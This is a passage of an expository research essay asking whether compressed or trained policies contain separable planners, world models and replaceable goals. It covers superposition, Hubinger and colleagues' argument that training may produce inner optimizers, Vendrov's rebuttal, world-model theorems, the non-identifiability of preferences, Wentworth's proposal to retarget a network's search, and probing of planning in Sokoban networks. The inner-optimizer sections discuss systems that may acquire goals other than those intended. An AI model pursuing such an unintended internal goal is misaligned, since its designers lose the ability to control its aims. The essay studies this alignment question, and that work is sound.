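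By this standard, the pentagon is modular in the sense that someone can remove one function without breaking the others. Changing a feature is harder. Rotating feature 2's arrow by 20° towards feature 3's leaves the two only 52° apart, and turning on feature 3 then makes feature 2 come out as 0.44 instead of 0. An editor who moves one arrow may therefore have to adjust its neighbours too.

Unlike the discount and tax in the merged till program, features in superposition usually stay recoverable, because a later layer has to read them. In both the codeword experiment and the compressed Tracr program, researchers could still find individual features or variables in the shared units. This is a serious objection to treating superposition as evidence for thorough entanglement.

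In those small networks, however, researchers knew in advance which features to look for. In large models they have to discover them, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions at a time. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the directions found are the features the model uses. Researchers also have yet to show that a whole function, such as a planner, could be separated as cleanly as a column of weights.

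### Entanglement without compression

Units can also respond to several features even when a layer has enough units to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two units and two features, a and b. One unit could hold a + b and the other a − b. Both units would respond to both features, but the features' directions would still be at right angles, and the layer would have saved no space. The agent that recoded its memory of the door and the rain is a similar case. Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition.

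Random starting weights are one cause of this sharing. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network with random weights already contains the AND of every pair of features, spread over its neurons in a form a later layer could read. Training could keep and use these mixtures even without any pressure to compress.

The strongest evidence that training itself matters comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. It compared networks that draw the same image, some produced by open-ended evolution and others trained by gradient descent, the standard method. The gradient descent networks had fractured and entangled representations, which the evolved networks largely avoided. Both kinds drew the same image, so the task alone can't explain the difference.

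The fractures are hard to explain as compression, since a shortest program would merge redundant pieces wherever that saved space. These networks are therefore entangled but not especially compact, so their weights are poor evidence about what the shortest program for the same image would look like.

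## Is one shared planner the shortest description of many skills?

The argument for a shared planner is that a shortest program would not repeat the same code for each skill. If one procedure can work out what to do for many goals in many environments, writing it once should take less space than writing out every skill.

### Separate rules or shared parts

Suppose a policy must achieve each of n goals in each of n environments. Writing a separate rule for every pair of goal and environment takes n² rules. A program with one planner, n goal descriptions and n world models has only 2n + 1 parts, because the planner can combine any goal with any model.

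Invented sizes show how the two programs compare. A separate rule takes 1,000 bits. The planner takes 50,000 bits, each world model 5,000 and each goal 200, and every model and every goal needs another 100 bits for its interface with the planner. The lengths are then

separate rules: 1,000n²

shared planner: 50,000 + 5,400n

| Goals and environments (n) | Separate rules, in bits | Shared planner, in bits | Interfaces within the planner version |
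|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,000 | 66,200 | 600 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 104,000 | 2,000 |
| 11 | 121,000 | 109,400 | 2,200 |
| 20 | 400,000 | 158,000 | 4,000 |

The planner version is shorter than separate rules from n = 11. At n = 20, merging all its parts and removing every interface would make it 2.5 per cent shorter, while going back to separate rules would make it two and a half times as long. As in the break-even rule, interfaces hardly matter when the modules are large. Merging might also let the planner and the models share common code, but that is itself reuse. Interface costs may therefore be a reason to expect entangled parts, but not 400 separate rules.

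The result depends on the policy having many goals in the same environment. With g goals and e environments, the separate rules take 1,000ge bits and the planner version takes 50,000 + 5,100e + 300g. With only one goal, the planner version is never shorter, because each new environment adds a 5,100-bit model to it and only a 1,000-bit rule to the program with separate rules. With only one environment, the planner version is shorter if there are 79 or more goals. If there are as many goals as environments, but the policy has only five goals in each environment, separate rules are shorter for any number of environments. With six goals per environment, the planner version is shorter if there are 84 or more environments.

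A policy that learns about its environment while acting doesn't need to store a model of each one. If the learning procedure takes 30,000 bits, plus 100 for its interface, replacing the stored models with it shortens the program once there are at least six environments. At n = 20 the program shrinks from 158,000 bits to 86,100, and further environments don't make it longer. This is closer to Altair's picture of an agent, in which the world model starts without knowledge of the environment.

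### From one maze to every maze

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) used compression to argue that training might produce systems that search. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally, through plans for example, for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designers did the searching and the cap does none.

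Their argument is that some tasks need a complex policy, while training tends to favour simple ones. A search procedure is a compressed version of the policy it produces, because the program has to encode only how to find the right actions and not the actions themselves. Their example is a program that receives a maze and must output a path through it. Here is a complete search in Python, where `maze` lists the neighbours of each cell:

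```
def solve(maze, start, end):
    paths = [[start]]
    seen = {start}
    for path in paths:
        if path[-1] == end:
            return path
        for cell in maze[path[-1]]:
            if cell not in seen:
                seen.add(cell)
                paths.append(path + [cell])
```

It extends every path one cell at a time until one reaches the end. The listing has 288 characters, or about 2,300 bits as plain text. A program for one particular maze could instead store the turns, using one bit for each junction with two ways forward. The stored route is shorter if the route has 100 junctions, but the search is shorter once there are more than about 2,300. Selecting for short programs could then produce a program that solves every maze, even if training contained only one.

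The search program is short partly because it receives the maze as input. If it had to store the maze too, the list of turns would probably be shorter, since a map also has to describe the dead ends. Relatedly, Hubinger and colleagues note that a system can be much simpler if it works out the important features of its environment while running.

Search has no advantage on some tasks. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and Hubinger and colleagues expect little benefit from compression when a system has to classify random noise, because noise has no common structure to exploit. In chess, Go and shogi, by contrast, one strategy, a search guided by heuristics, works well across a vast number of positions.

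Hubinger and colleagues also have an argument about training effort, which doesn't involve program length. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can apply P bits in total, and the task comes in N versions that each need a completely different policy. Training spends f(x) bits on producing a policy that can apply x bits of search of its own, and spreads the rest over the N versions. Each version then receives

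(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 20 versions, the best choice is x = 10, and each version gets 505 bits instead of the 500 it would get without search. With 200 versions, the best choice is to spend the whole budget on search, and each version gets 100 bits instead of 50. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, including that producing a good searcher takes the same effort however varied the task is. The model and the length calculation both imply, for different reasons, that variety favours search.

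### A planner that calls itself

In the essay on general-purpose search, Wentworth strengthens the argument by noting that search is recursive. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route planner searches for routes from Los Angeles to places in between, such as Sacramento. It can do this by calling itself with a new destination, which a planner with Seattle built into it could not do. Recursion therefore gives a shared planner many goals even when the policy has only one final goal. In the single-environment calculation, one goal that breaks into 79 subproblems is enough to make the planner version shorter, if each subproblem would otherwise need its own rule.

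Wentworth also argues that a single planner could be both general and efficient. Practical search relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that direct it towards promising options. A general planner doesn't need to store an enormous number of these for different tasks, because it can generate them by a general method called relaxation. It ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer as a guide. For example, if a maze had no walls, the shortest path to the exit would be a straight line, so the planner can first try directions that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit.

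Wentworth says heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal, because the same few constraints apply to most goals in a given environment. Someone with very little free time, for example, does well to start with the calendar when planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the shops.

The length of the planner version depends heavily on this claim. If each environment needs one 1,000-bit heuristic, the planner version at n = 20 grows from 158,000 bits to 178,000. If every pair of goal and environment needs its own, it grows to 558,000 bits, longer than the 400 separate rules. Wentworth supports the claim with everyday examples and reasoning about shared constraints, but not with measurements, and it is unclear how far the claim holds in environments whose goals have less in common.

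In a comment, Thane Ruthenis added a reason to expect general search that doesn't depend on description length. Agents in the real world often meet new situations for which they could not have memorised a response. When failure in those situations is fatal, selection directly favours generality. Wentworth agreed that the essay had missed this.

### Short to write, slow to run

Description length doesn't measure running time. An extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is about as short as a sorting program can be, but a list of 10 different items needs 3.6 million shuffles on average, and a list of 20 needs more than two billion billion.

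*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) uses bogosort to argue that the compression argument describes human programmers better than it describes training. Programmers want short programs because their time is valuable, and the shortest exact solution is usually some kind of search. Training a neural network instead fixes the amount of computation in advance, for example 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, and selects for the best approximate policy within that limit. Any search inside the network uses computation that could have gone into a better policy without search.

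That budget comes to five billion operations. Suppose a chess program needs 1,000 operations to judge a position, and each position has about 30 legal moves. The program can then judge five million positions, enough to look four single moves ahead (810,000 positions) but not five (24 million). Heuristics would let it look further along promising lines, but a network that had learned to recognise good moves directly might play better with the same computation.

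How much this counts against search depends on how heavily we penalize running time. If each doubling of the running time counted as one extra bit of length, looking six moves ahead in the chess example would add only about 30 bits, and a short search program would still have a lower total than a long list of rules. A fixed limit on running time would rule out the search altogether.

Hubinger and colleagues had expected the same tension. They suggested that penalizing length favours inner search, while penalizing running time favours heuristics worked out in advance. They also conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can search internally. They offered no proof, but the conjecture is plausible because a circuit would need a separate copy of the search step for every candidate.

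Vendrov contrasts two game-playing systems from DeepMind. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches through tens of thousands of positions before each move. AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a very high level, and Vendrov thinks it very likely doesn't search like this. AlphaZero's network can also choose moves without the search, after training to imitate the search's results. Some of the computation then happens once, during training, instead of before every move.

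Researchers also disagree about whether training favours compactness. Wentworth argues that if a policy needs fewer parameters, the others are free to vary, so more settings of the network produce that policy and training is more likely to find one of them. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov objected that it should then be possible to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice, performance fell sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that if half the directions in parameter space were free, that would already be a large effect. Free directions also need not line up with individual parameters, so a network with a million of them doesn't necessarily have a million weights that anyone could delete.

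Vendrov's objection has limits, some of which Vendrov pointed out. In randomly generated mazes there may be no shortcut that beats search, so even a slight preference for simplicity could favour search. Evolution does select for short descriptions, because a genome has to specify a whole brain in limited space. After reading Wentworth's case for general heuristics, Vendrov became much more inclined to expect trained networks to contain efficient search algorithms, but still thought the argument from compactness was wrong for networks of the time.

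Vendrov accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, which can run the same step repeatedly. The transformers of 2022 passed each input through a fixed number of layers. Mainstream reasoning models now gain extra steps by writing more text before they answer, and *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, describes a language model that can repeat one block of layers as many times as needed. The block uses the same weights on every pass, so a network can search through candidates without storing a separate copy of the step for each candidate. This removes an obstacle to inner search, but it doesn't show that such models search.

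Training could also fail to find a planner that would be both short and fast enough. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of a search algorithm may need to be in place before it improves performance. If every partial version performs worse than a set of simple rules, training will tend to keep the rules.

### Environments that need no planner

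The calculation with n² rules assumes that each pair of goal and environment needs its own rule. This assumption fails badly in Altair's loop-free mazes, where keeping to the left wall always works. Without loops, the wall leads along both sides of every corridor, including the one with the exit, so an agent following it walks each corridor at most twice. For 20 such mazes, the shortest policy is one rule of perhaps a few hundred bits, and 20 world models would add unnecessary length.

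The wall-following rule fails if the policy has to take the shortest route, or if the maze has loops that a wall-follower can circle forever. Search becomes more attractive in those cases.

Even the varied environments that Altair calls for may not need a planner. A heating controller that has to reach n target temperatures in n houses needs one formula, one number for how quickly each house warms up, and one number for each target. If the formula takes 500 bits and each number takes 20, the program for 20 houses and 20 targets is 1,300 bits long. The program's length grows linearly with n, and it reuses the same formula for all 400 house-target pairs, but it calculates how much heat to supply without comparing alternatives.

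The calculation therefore favours a program with one part for each goal, one for each environment and a shared method of combining them. The shared method needs to be a planner only if no shorter one exists. Controlling heating, for example, takes only a simple formula, whereas nobody knows a short formula for the best move in chess.

Wentworth and Vendrov's disagreement over the word "search" is partly about this. Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Wentworth includes any process that can take any of a broad range of goals and return a plan. Gauss–Jordan elimination solves systems of equations directly, without trying any candidates, so Vendrov finds it strange to call it a search. Oliver Sourbut made a similar objection to Wentworth's definition. The argument from reuse supports search in Wentworth's broad sense much better than it supports a procedure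 that compares predicted outcomes.

### A large stock of small routines

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* interprets language models as a vast stock of short routines. This directly challenges the expectation of a shared planner, because language models handle many goals in many settings, which is where a planner would be expected. On hard problems, the models often appear to niplav to try one strategy after another, making little use of the details of earlier failures. A planner with a good world model would presumably learn more from each failure.

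The account rests partly on how few steps a single pass through the network allows. In GPT-3, one matrix multiplication adds up 12,288 products for each number it outputs. If the additions happen in pairs, this takes about 14 rounds, and a pass contains a limited number of such operations. After each pass, the model adds one token to the text, and niplav estimates that a token carries about 10 bits. Niplav suspects that a general search needs long chains of calculation on a world model, and that a 10-bit channel between passes makes such chains awkward.

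Commenters pointed out that the channel is wider than this, because a transformer can also read the internal states that earlier layers computed at earlier positions in the text. niplav also concedes that long chains of written reasoning allow far more sequential steps, and had not worked out how much this affects the argument. If a model writes down an option, predicts its result in the next paragraph and then rejects it, the search is spread over many passes and doesn't have to fit in one.

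The number of routines is another difficulty. niplav guesses that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion routines. At 16 bits per parameter, the whole model has 16 trillion bits, which at that upper limit is 0.016 bits per routine. Routines could be that numerous only if nearly everything about them came from shared parts. One commenter similarly objected that weights to hold the circuits are scarce. The same commenter expected many short circuits in series, with the output of each determining which runs next, and thought that a large enough structure of this kind could be very agentic.

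So even if the shallow-circuits reading is right, it describes a stock of routines that combine freely, not 400 unrelated rules. That is a form of reuse, and it could be compact. Another commenter noted that many shallow circuits could together encode a world model. But the reading does call into question whether a single procedure does the planning.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

The strongest mathematical support for world models comes from *General agents contain world models*. The paper responds to the view, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks made famous in 1991, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. Its theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can reach any state from any other. A goal is a chain of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such chains. For every goal, the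 agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

The proof recovers the environment's probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup with an unknown probability p, and the robot will make 100 attempts. An observer gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- raise its left arm first, and then succeed at most r times;
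- raise its right arm first, and then succeed more than r times.

If p is 0.3, a competent robot raises its right arm when r is 10, because it will probably succeed more than 10 times. When r is 50, it raises its left arm. The observer repeats the question for every r and notes where the robot switches. The switch comes at about 30, which reveals that p is about 0.3 without any look inside the robot. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model, and the error in each probability is at most

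√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the estimate is within 0.07 of p, and with n = 1,001 it is within about 0.02. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001 and n is 101, the possible error is almost five times p, so the agent could know little about such events. A second theorem shows that if an agent only has to achieve goals at the next step, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

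Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth they tested, the agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and their average error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents could handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments the agent can only partly observe. Randomising therefore doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment, although the recovered model is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent need only handle goals with two alternatives, a much smaller set.

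*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent generally cannot be competent at everything when the world is much bigger than the agent. To be competent at a limited set of goals, it needs an accurate model only of the transitions that matter for those goals.

These results mean that if a policy can achieve long and varied goals in an environment, its rules must already contain the information in a world model, however the programmer wrote them. So in the example with invented sizes, the 5,000-bit model doesn't add length to the planner version alone. If the goals are few or short, the rules can leave out most of that information, which fits the earlier result that separate rules are shorter when each environment has only five goals.

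But the theorem does not show that the model is a separate part, since 400 separate rules that made the same choices as the planner would yield the same models. Richens and colleagues state that it proves the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. The bounty terms Wentworth set out in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) require more than this.

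Part of the confusion comes from the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to learned simulators, video generators and several other things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models, then explores two ways to provide one, both compatible with the theorem. One keeps the world model separate from the agent, and the other trains a single network to do both jobs.

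Together, the theorem and the chain rule limit how much an explicit world model can add to a program's length. Take a finite table of the agent's choices that includes its answers to all the bets. A fixed procedure computes the world model from this table, so the model adds almost no information to it. By the formula for intermediate results, the shortest program that first writes out the model and then produces the table is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the table. This is true however complex the model is, as long as the agent is general enough. The bound holds regardless of how the program gets from the model to the choices, so the program could use the model only to check guesses, like the program that combined two libraries.

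## Would a planner inside a compressed policy remain a separate part?

Suppose the shortest policy for a wide range of tasks contains one planner and uses it for every task. Anyone who wants to change the policy's goal still has to find the planner and where it gets that goal. The goal might be a single entry that is easy to overwrite, or it might be written into the planner in so many places that changing it means rewriting the planner.

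### A planner with its goal built in

If one of a program's inputs never changes, a programmer can work out in advance everything that depends only on that input. Computer scientists call this partial evaluation. It turns a general program p, which takes a goal g and a situation s, into a specialised program p_g that takes only the situation:

p_g(s) = p(g, s) for every situation s

For example, suppose a robot crosses an open floor one square at a time. This planner chooses its next square:

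```
def step(x, y, gx, gy):
    moves = [(x+1, y), (x-1, y), (x, y+1), (x, y-1)]
    return min(moves, key=lambda m: abs(m[0]-gx) + abs(m[1]-gy))
```

The second line is a miniature world model, which lists where each of the four possible moves would take the robot. The third line picks the result closest to the goal (gx, gy). If the goal is always the corner of the floor at (0, 0), the planner simplifies to this:

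```
def step(x, y):
    return (x-1, y) if x > 0 else (x, y-1)
```

Both versions choose the same move from every square except the goal, where the robot stops. The specialised version has 58 characters instead of 141 and no longer predicts or compares anything. The 0 in `x > 0` is left over from the goal, but changing it to 3 wouldn't send the robot to column 3, because the program can no longer move the robot right.

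Specialising doesn't always hide the goal. For a goal at (3, 5), the last line becomes

```
    return (x-1, y) if x > 3 else (x+1, y) if x < 3 else (x, y-1) if y > 5 else (x, y+1)
```

and a programmer can still choose a new goal by changing both 3s and the 5. This version has 104 characters. A robot that needs both goals would need 162 characters for the two specialised versions, so the general planner is shorter, even with the few extra characters that state the goal in each call.

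A specialised program can also be longer when there is only one goal. If the floor has walls, specialising the planner to one floor plan and one goal may mean running the search in advance and storing a direction for every square. For a million squares, at two bits each, the directions take two million bits. If the walls follow a simple repeating pattern, a program that stores the pattern and searches when needed might take only a few thousand bits. This shorter program would keep its search. It would probably keep its goal too, as a constant in the line that checks whether a path has reached it.

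A short program may therefore keep a fixed goal as a separate piece of data, but it doesn't have to. A goal that varies while the policy runs is much more likely to stay separate, because the program has to read it from somewhere and can't compute all the goal's consequences beforehand. Similarly, Kashtan and Alon's evolved circuits stayed modular only while their goals kept changing.

### The same policy with the opposite goal

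Recovering a planner and a goal from a finished policy is harder still, because many pairs produce the same policy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) studied this problem for people, whose choices reflect both what they want and how well they plan. A reward function R scores every action in every state. A planner p is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, whether it plans well or badly. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

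Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and follows π anyway. One might hope to rule out such pairs with Occam's razor, by choosing the pair with the shortest description. But three degenerate pairs are always close to the shortest:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for every action |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π would take, 0 for any other |
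| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π would take, 0 for any other |

The proof starts from the shortest pair that fits π. Applying its planner to its reward function produces π, and a few short instructions then turn π into any of the degenerate pairs in the table. If those instructions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. For example, if the shortest pair is 10,000 bits long and c is 200, each degenerate pair is at most 10,200 bits long. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if c is small in that language.

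Any sensible pair (p, R) has a counterpart (−p, −R) that gives the same policy. The planner −p reverses the sign of its reward function before using it, so −p(R) = p(−R) and −p(−R) = p(R). The same behavior could come from a robot that wants to reach the corner and plans well, or from one that wants to stay away from the corner and chooses the worst move every time. The two descriptions differ in length by at most c bits.

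More observation can't resolve this, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. Even when researchers assume a particular kind of planner, several reward functions typically fit the same policy, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis to world models and examines what an agent might do in new conditions if several world models fit its past behaviour.

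### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the pair people would consider correct is longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that a correct pair has to specify human biases in great detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes.

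One critic replied that the correct pair could still be the shortest way to generate the policy. A correct pair may be very complicated, but so is human behaviour. If the shortest program for the policy applies the correct planner to the correct reward function, the degenerate pairs must also contain that program and are slightly longer.

The critic also argued that the conjecture's reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and that division also has degenerate versions, such as one where the initial conditions are an empty void and the "laws" are a list of everything that happens. If Occam's razor can find the right laws despite such alternatives, the existence of similar alternatives for preferences doesn't by itself show that the razor fails there.

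If the policy and the pair are finite strings, the pair takes more bits to describe than the policy. By the chain rule, the number of extra bits is, up to a constant, the length of the shortest procedure that extracts the pair from the policy's shortest program. The critic is right if a short procedure can extract the correct pair, and Armstrong and Mindermann are right if the procedure needs thousands of bits of human judgement. No one has found a short procedure, which is some evidence for their conjecture.

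The mirror image is a separate problem, because it is about as long as the original pair whoever is right. A difference of c bits can still matter, though. If each extra bit halves a description's probability, a pair that is ten bits shorter than its mirror image is about 1,000 times as likely. But which of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language, so the difference in length is a weak basis for deciding what someone wants.

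*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case in which a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough extra information for an algorithm to make sense of psychology papers and other writing, and so to separate the remaining preferences and biases. In the pessimistic case, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for this. Armstrong points out that the brain often reuses its parts. The moral preference for purity, for example, draws on disgust. Such reuse could make preferences hard to isolate.

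Someone who can read a policy's program learns more than its behaviour alone would show, and might find a planner and a goal stored separately. But the argument about length gives no reason to expect this. In a later discussion, one reader objected that module boundaries add little length, while modular code avoids a lot of copying. The reply was that separating preferences from everything else is unlikely to be the division that shortens a program most. This fits the compiler evidence, where the most useful shared fragments rarely matched a job a programmer would recognise. The critic who defended Occam's razor also expected the simplest program for human behaviour to have many components, and doubted that it would divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

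### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) depends on finding such a division in a trained network. The aim is to make an AI system pursue what people intend. Using tools that reveal how a network works inside, researchers would find the system's internal concept for a suitable target, such as what its user intends, and its general search process. They would then rewire the search process to look for ways to achieve the target.

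This requires the system to have a usable concept of the target and a search process that accepts different goals. People would also have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence. But if it worked, designers would set the goal directly, which would remove the danger that training gives the system a different goal from the one they intended.

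Partial evaluation is a reason to doubt that the search would have a replaceable goal. In the comments on the proposal, one reader asked why, if a system only ever pursues one goal, training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts for that goal. Another gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines a search with rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. Someone could tell the search to maximise the number of pawns instead, but the rules and the tables of solved endgames would be of little use for this.

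A search may also examine very few plans. If a system generates ten plans and picks the best, most of the work goes into generating them. Changing how it picks would make little difference if all ten plans served the old goal.

Wentworth's reply relied on general heuristics and recursion, the same two points as the essay on general-purpose search. Researchers would need to retarget only the outermost call, which starts the whole search. Recursion is a good reason to expect a search to have a replaceable goal for its subproblems, because those vary while the policy runs. But the final goal may never vary, so it could still be built into the code that makes the outermost call.

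Wentworth's example of retargeting is an office worker who has to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice one week and ship books abroad the next. Chatbots are similar, since every prompt can bring a new task. In both cases the goal arrives as an input, so it probably exists somewhere as separate data. Aims that stay the same from task to task needn't be stored separately.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) reports an attempt to retarget a small agent trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. It found no goal-directed reasoning that could be given a new goal. According to the project's page, *Searching for Goals*, the agent instead had reflexes that depended on its goal and were at least partly retargetable. The result shows that an agent can respond to goals without a general search, but it leaves open whether larger agents have a replaceable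 goal.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers have found much clearer signs of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks use a recurrent design from 2019 and were trained by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or world model.

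In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in one such network, which plays on an 8×8 board. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect features as directions in a layer's activity. For each square, one set of probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either set could also predict "never".

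A probe that saw only the 32 numbers for one square did almost as well as one that also saw the eight neighbouring squares, so the network stores each step of the plan at the square where that step will happen. But the plan was present in all three layers, so no single layer is the planner.

When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, perhaps because the network used the extra steps to improve its plan. They also saw routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

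To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Long route for the player | Long route for a box |
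|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Edits in random directions worked in 28 to 34 per cent of the player levels and 4 to 32 per cent of the box levels. The plans are therefore causes of the network's behaviour. However, these edits changed only the route, and the goal was still to get every box onto a target.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network of the same design and worked out much of how it makes its plans. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer keeps for every square, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 as path channels, which hold the planned moves of the player or the boxes. They then erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step:

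- Erasing this from all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent.
- Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.
- Erasing it from the 37 other channels lowered the share by 10.5 per cent.

The plan is thus concentrated in some channels, but it isn't completely separate from the rest of the network. The procedure that builds the plan is harder to separate, because it uses small tables of weights that have several functions. They extend a route from one square to the next, and they also contain part of a world model, since they encode where each push would take a box. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which the same tables pass back along a route to erase it, so that another route can replace it.

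The network's preferences are split in a similar way. Target squares differ from level to level, and several channels mainly record their locations. Training also deducts 0.1 points for every step, but the network doesn't seem to store this penalty in the values it gives to routes. It favours short routes because they usually connect a box to a target sooner, and the first route to connect tends to suppress the others. As partial evaluation would lead us to expect, the network keeps the varying goal as data and has the fixed preference for short routes built into how the planner works.

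Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as an example of the inner optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues predicted. That seems right about the search, but Hubinger's definition also requires the objective to be explicitly represented, and the network's preference for short routes isn't.

Knowing the mechanism did help Taufeeque and colleagues get the network to solve a 40×40 level, though it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They made the extension weights 1.4 times as strong, which kept longer routes stable. They also found path channels and the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

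Part of this order comes from the network's design. The network applies the same weights at every square and keeps a separate set of numbers for each, so it was likely to reuse its planning steps and to store plans square by square. Training also did not select for a short description. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

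### What a robust finite machine must contain

A theorem from Dovetail's research fellowship is meant to show, from performance alone rather than by examining one network, that all sufficiently good policies share some internal structure. It assumes that a policy is a machine with a finite number of internal states. The machine reads its starting position, its goal and everything that has happened so far as one string of symbols. Each symbol updates the machine's state, and the final state determines its next action.

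In the theorem, the machine acts in a series of growing environments, each including the earlier ones and their goals. The machine's performance in an environment is the sum of its probabilities of success over every combination of starting position and goal. Its robustness is how fast this sum grows as the environments get larger.

A lookup table has a finite number of entries and uses one default action in every situation they don't cover. Suppose its entries cover 1,000 combinations of starting position and goal. In an environment with a million combinations, it takes the default action at every step in the other 999,000. So in the long run, its performance can't grow faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action.

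So a policy that is more robust than every single-action policy can't be a lookup table. It must have at least two actions that it chooses for infinitely many inputs. Since the machine has finitely many states, it can produce each of these actions after going round some loop of states any number of times. These count as two "classifying" cycles in the proof, but they can be the same loop. For example, a two-state machine could switch states at every symbol and so alternate between two actions.

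A policy can have the loops that the theorem requires without containing a planner. For example, a thermostat needs only two states to turn the heating on when the last reading was cold and off when it was warm. If the goals are to keep more and more houses at a comfortable temperature, this policy can be far more robust than always heating or never heating. It has the required loops, but it doesn't predict or search, and it has no goal that someone could replace. The proof also works when the environment stays the same and only the set of goals grows. The fellowship's account suggests extending the theorem to Turing machines and adding assumptions about the environment that might force a policy to contain a world model, a search process or a representation of values.
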